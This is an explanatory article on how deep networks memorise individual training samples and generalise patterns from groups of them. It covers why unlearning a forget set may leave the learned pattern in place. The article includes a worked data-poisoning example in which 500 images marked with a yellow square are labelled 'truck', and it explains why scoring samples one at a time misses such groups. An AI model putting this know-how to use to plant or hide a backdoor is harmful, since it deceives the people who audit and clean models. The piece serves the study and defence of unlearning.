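# Memorisation and property generalisation in deep networks: why deleting training samples may not delete the patterns they taught

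## What a network takes from its training data

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Given a photograph, an image classifier returns one name from a fixed list, such as cat, dog or truck. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Engineers start the parameters at random values and give the network many samples, each made up of an input and a label, which is the answer the network should give. An algorithm (usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, which works through the samples in small batches) then adjusts the parameters to bring the network's answers closer to the labels. One pass through all the samples is called an epoch, and training can take dozens or hundreds of epochs.

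The training data are the samples that shape a network's parameters. Engineers keep other samples aside, the test data, to check how the network does on inputs it wasn't trained on. A network that does well on them generalises. Textbooks used to warn against giving a model too much freedom, because a curve with enough bends can pass through any set of points and still be useless between them. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of how the field's views have shifted, traces this worry to classical learning theory, which gave no assurance that a model able to fit anything would do well on new data. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than training samples. By that reasoning they should do badly on new data, but most of the time they don't.

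Training data contain bad samples. An annotator labels cats as dogs, a collection scraped from the web carries a social bias, or an attacker adds samples altered to make the network misbehave (poisoned samples). Anyone who finds such samples after training will want to remove their effect. Machine unlearning methods change a trained network to remove the effect of some of its training data. The forget set is the training samples whose effect the method is told to remove. The retain set is the rest of the training data, including any bad samples that nobody has found. Retraining means training a new network from scratch on the retain set, which is slow and costly.

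Whether unlearning works depends on what the network learned from the forget set. It may have memorised the samples, so that it assigns those inputs their training labels. It may also have learned a pattern the samples share, which it now applies to inputs it has never seen. Removing the memorised labels does not guarantee removing the pattern.

### The random-label experiment

The clearest evidence that networks can store samples comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), in which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues broke the connection between images and their labels in two standard collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1,281,167 in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they trained reduced versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks (networks that scan an image for local features), and two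 fully connected networks, or multi-layer perceptrons, with one and three hidden layers. All four had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, at least 24 for every training image. On ImageNet they trained the full-sized Inception V3.

The baseline run used the true labels. In the runs with partly random labels, each label had a probability *p* of being replaced by a class drawn at random. The value of *p* ranged from 0 to 1, and at 1 the labels had no relation to the images. The random labels stayed the same in every epoch, so a network could memorise them. Other runs altered the images instead. One applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image, another rearranged each image differently, and a third replaced each image with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the dataset.

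With the usual aids against overfitting switched off, the accuracies came out as follows.

| Network and data | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
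| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

On unseen images, the random-label networks do no better than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. On the training images they are nearly perfect. The same architectures also fitted their training data almost completely with true labels (100% on CIFAR-10, 99.53% on ImageNet), so training accuracy alone does not show whether a network has learned about cats or stored fifty thousand arbitrary image-label pairs. Zhang and colleagues kept the training settings the same for random labels, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Regularisers, which are meant to discourage memorisation, did little to stop it. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of ImageNet's random labels.

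The networks fitted the damaged pictures too. They started learning sooner on scrambled pixels and pure noise than on random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do. Zhang and colleagues report training curves for the runs with damaged pictures, but no table of test scores.

The results with partly random labels are more informative for anyone with bad data. At every level of corruption, the network fitted its CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly, while its test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. At intermediate levels, the same network learned from whatever signal remained in the labels and also memorised the noise.

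A short piece of mathematics in the paper makes the capacity to store less mysterious. Take *n* distinct inputs *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, each a list of *d* numbers, and any targets *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. A network with one hidden layer can compute

f(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(⟨a, z⟩ − bⱼ, 0).

Choose *a* so that the products xᵢ = ⟨a, zᵢ⟩ all differ, number the inputs in increasing order of xᵢ, and place the thresholds between them: b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ < … < bₙ < xₙ. The lowest input now switches on only the first hidden unit, the next one switches on two units, and so on. So *w*₁ follows from *y*₁, *w*₂ from *y*₂ and the weight already found, and the rest in turn, whatever the targets are. The construction needs *d* numbers for *a*, *n* for the thresholds and *n* for the weights, 2*n* + *d* in all. For CIFAR-10, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours as in these experiments, that comes to 102,352, less than a tenth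 of what the smallest network in the table has. (The theorem says that suitable parameters exist. That gradient descent finds comparable ones is the experimental part.)

The experiment shows that a network can store arbitrary pairs, so limited capacity cannot be the reason this type of network generalises. Rademacher complexity, a classical measure of how well a class of models can match random plus-or-minus-one labels, is near its maximum of 1 for such networks, so guarantees based on it put no useful limit on test error. The experiment does not show that networks trained on true labels also only store their samples, or that they succeed on test data by lucky interpolation between stored points.

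### Storing and learning at once

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether networks store real data by brute force. If they did, every sample should be about equally hard to learn. The researchers trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and recorded which samples it classified correctly each time. Many real samples were classified correctly in nearly every run and others in almost none, whereas samples of noise differed much less. The researchers also trained networks on data with some of the labels corrupted. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the corrupted labels. These results suggest that networks learn shared patterns first and store the exceptions afterwards.

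The dispute over whether networks memorise individual samples or learn general patterns has largely dissolved, because the same network can do both. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a vision transformer (an image network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches) on ImageNet's correct labels, and also gave every training image a second, random label. One extra layer tried to predict the random label from the network's final internal representation. Only that layer was trained on the random labels, so nothing pushed the rest of the network to store them. By the end of training, the extra layer recovered about 70% of the random labels, but it failed when attached to an untrained network. Training on correct labels alone had therefore produced representations specific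 enough to tell many individual training images apart. The experiment shows that this information is present, but not how much the network's own answers depend on it.

Removing such information can raise or lower test accuracy. When Becker and colleagues penalised it until the extra layer did no better than chance, test accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but the same treatment of a different network on CIFAR-100 (a collection like CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) reduced test accuracy. One explanation for the drop, dating to Vitaly Feldman's 2019 work, is that some kinds of input appear only once or twice in the training data, and a network can get similar inputs right only by storing those few samples.

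*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) analyses interpolators, which are models that fit their training labels exactly. Any such model must store the label noise, measured as H(Y | X), the uncertainty about the label Y that remains once the input X is known. In the paper's running example, the noise flips the label with probability 0.2 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half, so the model must store ½h(0.2) + ½h(0.1) = 0.595 bits per sample, where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. How much of this noise the model expresses on new inputs is a separate question, and it is the one that matters to someone about to use the network.

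### What random labels leave behind

A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels still assigns labels to images it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues' test scores show that these labels are right no more often than guesses, but they could still be systematic. If every network trained on the same random labels gave a new image the label of the most similar training image, and all the networks measured similarity in the same way, they would give the same wrong answers, and the random labels would have a common effect on predictions for unseen images.

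Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this. They trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, identical in every respect except their random starting parameters, and then another 20 on true labels and 20 on images of random pixels. After each epoch they compared the class probabilities that the 20 networks gave to each image. Their measure of disagreement, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the single predictions:

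JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ),

with M = 20 networks, pₘ the prediction of network m and p̄ their average. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities, and large when each is confident of something different.

The random-label networks' predictions on the training images diverged for a while during training, then converged almost perfectly, as they must if the networks all fit the same labels. On unseen images, these networks grew steadily more confident and disagreed more and more. The predictions of networks trained on true labels stayed close together on both sets of images. In further runs with different starting parameters, the labels that random-label networks gave to an unseen image were spread evenly over the classes. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) had reached a similar conclusion seven years earlier, that networks have "one way to learn and N ways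 to memorize".

This is limited good news for deletion. Fifty thousand random labels changed the parameters a great deal but taught the networks almost no common rule about unseen images. Attri and Guth compare the disagreement among 20 networks with the level expected if each network's predicted class were independent of the others'. With random pixels, the disagreement is close to that level, but with natural images and random labels it is somewhat lower, so a trace of shared behaviour remains.

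It would be natural to conclude that a memorising network is a lookup table, with one independent entry per image. Attri and Guth's other experiment speaks against the simplest version of that. An independent entry should need the same number of presentations however many unrelated entries surround it. They trained on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 95%; since each epoch shows every image once, this is also the number of presentations per image. The number fell as the dataset grew, even for random labels, and followed

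t₉₅(n) = a + b/n.

For random labels, *a* was about 34.7 and *b* was between 72,000 and 78,000, so the fitted curve gives about 59 presentations per image with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000.

Multiplying the formula by *n* gives a total of *an* + *b* presentations, which looks like about 35 per image plus a fixed 75,000 or so to get training under way. The fixed number was nearly the same for true labels, random labels and random pixels. Perhaps, then, the images don't help one another in any interesting sense, and a larger dataset only spreads the start-up presentations over more images. Whether the images help one another or only share a start-up, the network is not a table of fully independent entries, but a shared start-up is a much smaller departure from one. Attri and Guth say that they have not identified the mechanism, and they ran each configuration only once. When they raised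 the batch size and the learning rate along with the dataset size, the advantage of a larger dataset disappeared for random pixels at the larger sizes.

An older result points the other way. Arpit and colleagues found that the number of epochs needed to fit noise rose substantially with the size of the dataset. They used fully connected networks, replaced inputs with Gaussian noise and trained to 100% accuracy, so the two set-ups differ in several ways and it's hard to say which matters. The direction of the effect probably depends on the network and how it is trained. The safer claim is that storage is not fully independent.

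None of these random-label runs used data augmentation, a standard part of practical training that alters each image slightly every time the network sees it, by cropping it, flipping it or shifting its colours. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, repeated the random-label experiment with augmentation, giving every altered version the same random label as its original. They also blended pairs of images together with their labels. The networks still fitted the random labels perfectly. To see what else the networks had learned, Anagnostidis and colleagues set aside the last layers and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the nearest internal representations. On CIFAR-10, a standard network, ResNet18, reached 76.2% accuracy this way, compared with 12.4% when trained without augmentation and 40.6% before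 any training. Training on true labels with augmentation gave a higher accuracy, 91.3%, but the network trained only on random labels had still learned features that help distinguish the true classes.

The proposed explanation is that augmentation multiplies the number of distinct inputs until the network can no longer store each one separately and must instead learn what the versions of one image have in common. Memorisation then happens in the last few layers, which fit the random labels but score no better than guessing on the true ones, while the earlier layers hardly fit the random labels. A control experiment supports this explanation. When the "versions" of an image were different photographs of the same true class, the useful features vanished and accuracy returned to about 12%, which indicates that the features had depended on the correlation between near-copies.

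Some information about the true classes survives even without augmentation. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained several kinds of network on labels shuffled to different degrees, then classified test images from the activity of single inner layers. With one exception, at least one layer predicted the true labels significantly better than the network's own output did. Part of this information may be structure that was already in the images and that training did not overwrite. Anagnostidis and colleagues' figures for random labels without augmentation are consistent with this. Accuracy at the earliest stage of the network fell only from 36.9% before training to 34.3% after it, while accuracy near the output fell sharply.

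The networks in these cases learned nothing about unseen images from the random labels. Their useful features came from the training images, and using those features required true labels, supplied afterwards.

### The mislabelled cats

Real labelling errors are seldom random, since an annotator who confuses two species tends to do so repeatedly. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) gives a small, clean example of what happens when a network is trained on such errors.

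In one experiment, researchers reduced CIFAR-10 to two labels, "animal" and "object", and flipped the label of each training cat to "object" with probability 30%. Cats are a tenth of the dataset, so this corrupted about 3% of all labels. They then trained a WideResNet, a strong convolutional network, until it made no errors on these labels. The trained network labelled roughly 30% of unseen cats as objects but rarely mislabelled other animals, even though it had never received the label "cat".

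This is odd because networks are usually described as minimising their errors. Seventy per cent of training cats carry the label "animal", so a classifier that always made the best guess would call every new cat an animal and be right each time. The network instead gives new cats each label in roughly the proportion it had in training. Nakkiran and Bansal checked this on the ordinary ten-class task by relabelling one class as another with probability *p*, which they varied from 0 to 1. An ideal classifier would keep predicting the original label until *p* reached one half, then switch completely to the other. The network's error rate on unseen images followed *p* closely throughout.

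They turned the observation into a conjecture. Call a way of dividing inputs into groups, L, distinguishable if the same kind of network, given the same number of samples labelled by group, would learn to assign new inputs to their groups with probability at least 1 − ε. The conjecture says that for a network f trained to zero error, and for every distinguishable L,

(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y),

where x is a new input, y is a label drawn as the training labels were, and the two distributions differ by no more than ε. In words, within any group that the network could learn to recognise, it hands out labels to new inputs in the proportions it met in training.

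The exceptions help explain the cat result. It fails for a multi-layer perceptron, which cannot tell cats from dogs well even with correct labels and so cannot treat cats as a separate group. It fails for a WideResNet stopped early, which has not yet fitted the mislabelled training cats and so has no wrong labels to reproduce. It also fails for ensembles, where many networks vote, because the vote recovers the majority label. Nakkiran and Bansal say they do not know exactly which data and networks the conjecture covers. The evidence for it is a broad set of experiments on networks, decision trees and kernel methods.

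This effect has been proved, under a mild condition, for a much simpler method, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps all its training samples and gives a new input the label of the most similar one. A new cat's nearest neighbour is probably a cat, and 30% of training cats are labelled "object", so about 30% of new cats are classified as objects. The classifier only stores samples, yet the error still spreads to unseen data, which somewhat blurs the division between storing and learning. Deleting the mislabelled cats from a nearest-neighbour classifier removes the effect, because each is stored as a separate entry. A network instead mixes what it learned from the cats into parameters that it also uses for every other input.

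The conjecture also makes the random-label results look less opposed to those for the mislabelled cats. If labels are fully random, every class of image carries all ten labels in equal shares, so a network that reproduces those shares will spread its answers evenly across the ten labels on unseen images of any class. Attri and Guth saw roughly this. The wrong labels on the cats, by contrast, are skewed within a group that the network can recognise, which is enough for about 1,500 bad samples to change its answers on unseen images of cats.

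### Memorisation and property generalisation

The two kinds of effect need separate names. Memorisation means that the network gives a training sample its label only because that sample was in the training data. The definition, which is close to Feldman's, rests on a comparison with a network that did not have the sample. An ordinary photograph of a truck is not memorised in this sense, because thousands of other trucks would have produced the same answer without it. A sample with a random label nearly always is. (Turning the comparison into a number gives the memorisation score, which the next section explains.)

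Property generalisation means that a group of training samples changes the network's predictions on samples it has never seen. The pattern is the regularity that the group teaches, such as "some cats are objects". *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "property generalisation", citing Nakkiran and Bansal, for the harm that a small amount of corrupted data can do to a network's behaviour on unseen inputs. Goel and colleagues concluded that machine unlearning should remove both memorisation and property generalisation, and that one has to look for memorisation on the forget set and for property generalisation on unseen samples. In their test, described later, they plant a confusion between two classes and then try to remove it.

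Both effects can occur in a single sample. If a training cat is labelled "object", the trained network classifies it as an object with certainty because it fits its training data. Had that cat been absent from training, the network would still classify it as an object about 30% of the time because of the other mislabelled cats, assuming it treated this cat like any other unseen cat. As a rough estimate, then, 70 of the 100 percentage points come from memorising that image and 30 come from the group. An unlearning method that removed only the 70 points would leave the network treating this cat as it treats every unseen cat, and the method could easily appear successful if only the forget set were checked.

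Random mislabelling is hard to classify under these definitions. Zhang and colleagues' partly random labels raised the error on unseen images, so the bad samples did change predictions beyond themselves. Yet when Goel and colleagues mislabelled samples at random, they could detect no generalised property with their measurements, while swapping labels between two chosen classes produced a clear one. This is probably because random errors spread their effect thinly over all classes, while consistent errors concentrate it on a few. How much of the damage lies outside the forget set depends on how alike the errors are, which can range from unrelated mistakes to one mistake repeated a thousand times.

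## Measuring what a group of samples did to a network

A single retraining can't show whether a network memorised a sample, because two networks trained on the same data from different random starts may classify a difficult image differently. Researchers therefore compare many networks trained with the sample to many trained without it. To measure property generalisation, they make the same comparison for a whole group of samples and test the networks on inputs outside the training data. The two measurements can have opposite results for the same samples.

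### The scores and their symbols

Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score is a difference between two probabilities:

mem(A, D, i) = P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ; f ∼ A(D)] − P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ; f ∼ A(D∖i)].

D is the training set, i is the index of a sample in it, xᵢ is that sample's input and yᵢ is its label, which may be wrong. A is the training procedure, f ∼ A(D) is a network trained by A on D, and D∖i is D without sample i. The probabilities are taken over everything random in training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the batches. A score near 1 means that networks give the sample its label only if they trained on it. A score near 0 usually means that networks learn the same answer from the other samples. The cat labelled "object" has a score of 0.7, because its own presence in the training set added 70 percentage points to the probability of that label, while the other mislabelled cats contributed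 30.

Cross-influence is the effect of sample i on a different sample j:

xinf(A, D, i, j) = P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ ; f ∼ A(D)] − P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ ; f ∼ A(D∖i)].

The only change is that the network now labels input xⱼ. A positive value means that training on i makes the label yⱼ more likely, and a negative value means that it makes yⱼ less likely. The term comes from *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), but the formula above is the version in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026). The original definition replaces sample i with a random one, so the training set keeps its size, and it uses a loss between 0 and 1 instead of counting matching labels.

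For a group G, the comparison leaves out all its members at once:

Δ(G, x, c) = P[f(x) = c ; f ∼ A(D)] − P[f(x) = c ; f ∼ A(D∖G)].

Here x is an input that was not in the training data, and c is the label that training on the group may have led the network to give x. If the group consists of photographs of cats labelled "object", then x is a new photograph of a cat and c is "object". The average of Δ over many such photographs measures how far the error has spread.

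Limiting the effect of each individual sample limits Δ only weakly. Kulynych and colleagues prove that if replacing any one sample changes the probability of any training outcome by at most η, then no sample's memorisation exceeds η. Differentially private training, which adds noise to the learning process, can guarantee such a limit. For k samples, the limit grows to kη. With η = 0.002, a group of 500 samples could in principle change a prediction completely, even though no member's memorisation exceeds 0.002.

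### Estimating the scores from random subsets

Computing memorisation scores directly from the definition takes too many training runs to be practical. Estimating one sample's score with a standard error of σ requires on the order of 1/σ² networks trained without that sample, and each sample needs its own set of networks. For 50,000 samples and σ = 0.1, this means about five million training runs.

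Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, reduced the number of networks needed to a few thousand by using every network for every sample. They trained each network on a random 70% of the training data. To estimate a sample's score, they took the share of networks trained on the sample that predict its given label and subtracted the same share among networks trained without it. They used the same networks to estimate the sample's influence on every test image. They trained 4,000 networks each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their error bound implies a standard error of at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000. The method measures a slightly different quantity, which is the sample's average score in a training set that lacks 30% of the data.

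On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. These were a mix of mislabelled, ambiguous and unusual images. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images, which means that many of them were useful. This fits Feldman's theory that networks have to store rare samples to get similar inputs right. Nothing in the data distinguishes these rare samples from labelling mistakes, so a network trained for the best accuracy stores both.

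The theory predicts pairs of images in which one memorised training image determines the network's prediction on one test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs with the same label, a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15, and found 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. When they removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images in those pairs fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy on the whole test set. A single sample can therefore noticeably affect predictions on unseen data, but usually only on one or two inputs that closely resemble it. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

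They also tried training one full network on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, while the full method had found 18,099. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training did not remove its influence, because the earlier layers had already learned from every image and placed the memorised ones close to others with the same label.

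### Five hundred marked images

Suppose a training set of 50,000 photographs contains one cat labelled "truck". It also contains 500 photographs of various animals, each labelled "truck" and marked with the same small yellow square in one corner. Every other label is correct.

| Samples left out | Chance of "truck" on the left-out images, before → after | Chance of "truck" on unseen images of the same type, before → after |
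|---|---|---|
| The mislabelled cat | 99% → 1% | Unmarked cats: 1.1% → 1.0% |
| One marked image | 99% → 98.5% | Marked animals: 98.00% → 97.99% |
| All 500 marked images | 99% → 1% | Marked animals: 98% → 1% |

The cat has a memorisation score of 0.98 and hardly any effect on predictions for other cats. A marked image has a score of 0.005, because the network can learn the same pattern from the other 499. Its effect on the prediction for an unseen marked animal is 0.0001. Adding up 500 such effects gives 0.05, but leaving the whole group out of training changes the prediction by 0.97.

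The sum goes wrong because it multiplies the last and smallest step by 500. Write p(k) for the chance of "truck" on an unseen marked animal when the training data contain k marked images. Leaving out one image measures p(500) − p(499). Leaving out all of them measures p(500) − p(0), which is the sum of 500 different steps:

p(500) − p(0) = [p(1) − p(0)] + [p(2) − p(1)] + … + [p(500) − p(499)].

If the first few dozen images teach the network nearly all of the pattern, removing one image from the full set changes little, and adding up these single-image effects underestimates the effect of the group. The sum can also be too large. If a pattern needed exactly 20 images and had exactly 20, removing any one would destroy it, so the sum would count the whole effect 20 times.

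Adding up the memorisation scores of individual samples therefore doesn't give the effect of the group, and samples with low scores can still teach the network a strong pattern. Sorting the training data by memorisation score would put the harmless cat near the top and the 500 marked images near the bottom, among the ordinary photographs. More careful measurement wouldn't help much, since detecting an effect of 0.0001 would take on the order of a hundred million networks.

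Experiments confirm that redundancy lowers the scores. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 were in groups of five that shared a question and had answers differing by a single token (a word or piece of a word). Including a unique record in training lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with 0.50 for a record with near-copies. Yet the models reproduced the answers with near-copies much more closely, so ranking the two kinds of record by their effect on their own loss would have put them in the wrong order. BLEU, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.36 for the answers with near-copies and 0.07 for the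 unique ones.

This experiment tests recall of stored text rather than the application of a pattern to new inputs, so it supports only the part of the example about the scores. The same thing happens without planted copies. In CIFAR-10, Meeus and colleagues found an image whose influence on its own prediction was 0.6680, while a near-duplicate's influence on that prediction was 0.6681. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used 400 models to estimate scores for text and found near-duplicates among the low-scoring texts, even in web text already filtered for them.

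The example also shows that a forget set can have a large effect on a network that has barely memorised any of its samples. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, argue that a network already behaves on barely memorised samples much like a retrained network, so there is little or nothing to remove. Triantafillou and colleagues reason in the same way about forget sets made up only of samples with very low scores. This reasoning is right when the retain set teaches the same thing, as it does for ordinary photographs of trucks, but it fails when the forget set holds all 500 marked images. Each has a score near zero, but a network retrained without them would give nearly every marked animal a different label. Whether there is anything to remove therefore depends on the effect of the forget set as a whole.

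### Predicting the effect of a group

Testing every suspicious group by retraining would be slow, so researchers have looked for ways to predict the result. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a simple formula to the outcomes of many training runs. For one chosen input x, the formula predicts the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class, from nothing but the list of samples in the training subset S′:

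predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all samples i in S′.

The weight θᵢ is sample i's contribution and θ₀ is a constant. To find the weights for CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the data, recorded each network's margin on every image, and fitted the weights by linear regression with a penalty that favours weights of zero. The predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' weights.

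This addition predicts the effect of removing a group surprisingly well. Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images, retrained, and compared the actual change in the margin with the predicted one. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a collection of satellite images. They also used the weights to find the groups that a prediction depends on most. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing 0.4% of the training data, chosen for that image, was enough to make the networks misclassify it. Mislabelling 35 well-chosen training images was also enough for half of the test images, which shows that consistent labelling errors have a much stronger effect than missing data.

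These weights can be added, unlike leave-one-out scores, because a datamodel measures each sample while half of the others are missing, so it captures some of the steps in p(k) below the top. How many it captures depends on the size of the subsets. Ilyas and colleagues, who also trained networks on 10%, 20% and 75% of the data, give the example of an ordinary plane against a blue sky. If the subsets are large, each will contain plenty of similar planes, the prediction will barely vary, and each plane may get a tiny weight although their total effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes lack most of the group, and its effect is then divided among the members. Random halves of the invented training set would each contain about 250 marked images, probably still enough to teach the mark in full. A datamodel fitted on halves could therefore miss the pattern too, though using the margin helps somewhat,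 because the margin can keep growing after the predicted label has stopped changing.

Influence functions are much cheaper, because they need only one trained network. They start from the question of how the trained parameters would move if the group counted slightly less in training, and extrapolate in a straight line to the group's complete removal. The predicted change in a quantity F, such as the output on one test input, is

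I(G) = ∇F(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂), with the sum over all i in G.

Here θ̂ is the trained parameters, ℓᵢ is the loss on sample i, and ∇ is the gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes with each parameter. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, and it describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Because H is the same for every group, the estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members.

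Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested this sum on logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and retrained the model without each group. They chose most groups so that their samples had similar inputs or similar effects. Ranking the groups by predicted effect gave nearly the true order, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted effects were often far from the true size, and usually too small.

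For identical copies of one sample in a two-class model, Koh and colleagues derive how much too small. To a close approximation, the effect of removing k copies is

I(G) / (1 − k·s),

where s is the share that one copy contributes to holding the parameters in place along its own direction. With the illustrative values k = 500 and s = 0.0018, the product k·s is 0.9 and the true effect is ten times the estimate. For one copy, the estimate is off by about 0.2%. The formula computes H with all the copies still present, but as they leave, less and less remains to resist the change. The correction is largest when few other samples point in the same direction, which is the situation of a mark that appears only on bad samples. Since it differs between groups, the ranking can fail as well, and Koh and colleagues constructed artificial cases in which the estimate even had the wrong sign.

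They left open whether the good rankings would carry over to neural networks. Ilyas and colleagues later found discouraging evidence. They used several methods, including influence functions, to search for the smallest group of training images whose removal would flip a prediction. Using datamodels, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 images would be enough for a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images. Their estimate using the best of the other methods was more than 600. An influence function may still help identify a group worth examining, but its estimate doesn't justify calling the group harmless.

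### The onion effect

A sample's memorisation score is defined relative to the training set D, so it can change when other samples are removed. Deleting 499 of the 500 marked images would leave the last one as the only marked image in the set, with a score near 1.

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, found something similar in ordinary data. They measured how easily an attacker can tell from a network's outputs that a sample was in its training data (membership inference), which is closely related to the memorisation score. After training 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, they deleted the 5,000 most exposed of the 50,000 images and repeated the procedure. With its false-positive rate fixed at 0.01%, the attack had originally identified 1.5% of the training images, but only 0.1% of those among the 45,000 less exposed images. If each image's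 exposure did not depend on the other images, that second rate should have stayed at 0.1% after the deletion. Instead it rose to 0.6%, as images that had been safe became exposed.

Carlini and colleagues ruled out several explanations for the effect. Two independent sets of 100,000 networks agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images, so noise was not the cause. Deleting 5,000 random images hardly changed the attack's success, so the smaller training set was not the cause either. The effect also persisted after they removed 5,275 duplicates. To test whether deletion had freed storage space for other images, they replaced the 5,000 deleted images with randomly labelled ones from CIFAR-100, and the results did not support that idea. They favour the explanation that an image is unusual only relative to the rest, so removing the most unusual images makes the next ones the most unusual.

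When someone cleans a dataset, scores computed before a deletion are therefore out of date after it. Deleting the highest-scoring samples is unlikely to produce a network that memorises nothing, and deleting them in smaller batches made no significant difference.

### What the measurements cost and where they fail

| Measurement | Networks trained |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out scores for 50,000 samples, standard error 0.1 | about 5,000,000 |
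| Datamodels on halves of CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | 300,000 |
| Exposure of CIFAR-10 images, before any deletion (Carlini and colleagues) | 200,000 |
| Memorisation and influence on CIFAR-100 (Feldman and Zhang) | 4,000 |
| Memorisation and influence on ImageNet (Feldman and Zhang) | 2,000 |
| Influence among 1,500 text records (Meeus and colleagues) | 1,000 |

Training hundreds of thousands of networks was practical only because the networks were tiny. A CIFAR-10 network for the datamodels took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so training all 300,000 took about a week on a machine with eight processors.

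Measuring one known group takes far less computation. It requires a few networks trained with the group, a few trained without it, and unseen inputs that carry the pattern. An effect as large as the one in the invented example would be obvious from two or three networks of each kind. But each network requires a full training run, which unlearning methods are meant to avoid. The measurement also requires a complete list of the group's members, because the comparison networks will learn the pattern from any that stay in the training data. And someone who doesn't know what the mark looks like cannot produce marked test images.

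Comparisons between retrained networks describe the average behaviour of the networks a training procedure would produce, and an individual network may differ from that average on individual inputs. An auditor who receives a finished network without its training data or training code cannot make the comparison. It is hardest to make for large language models. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that researchers who work on large pretrained models usually neither control the training data nor know which samples gave rise to a behaviour, and that their forget set may contain texts the model never trained on. Removing such a text would not change the training run, so there is no second run to compare with. The comparison is easier for fine-tuning, because the person doing it chooses the data and can repeat the run.

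## Deciding what has to be removed and how to tell that it is gone

Suppose an engineer finds 100 of the 500 photographs with the yellow square and applies an unlearning method to them. If the goal is a network that behaves just like one retrained without those 100 photographs, the method can succeed completely. But the retrained network would have learned from the other 400, so it would still call nearly every marked animal a truck. If the goal is to remove that pattern, the method has failed.

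Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have used the word "unlearning" for both standards without recognising the difference. Sample-level removal aims to match a network that never saw the forget set. Pattern-level removal aims to match a network that never saw any sample carrying the pattern. (They call sample-level removal "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for pattern-level removal.)

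### Two reference networks

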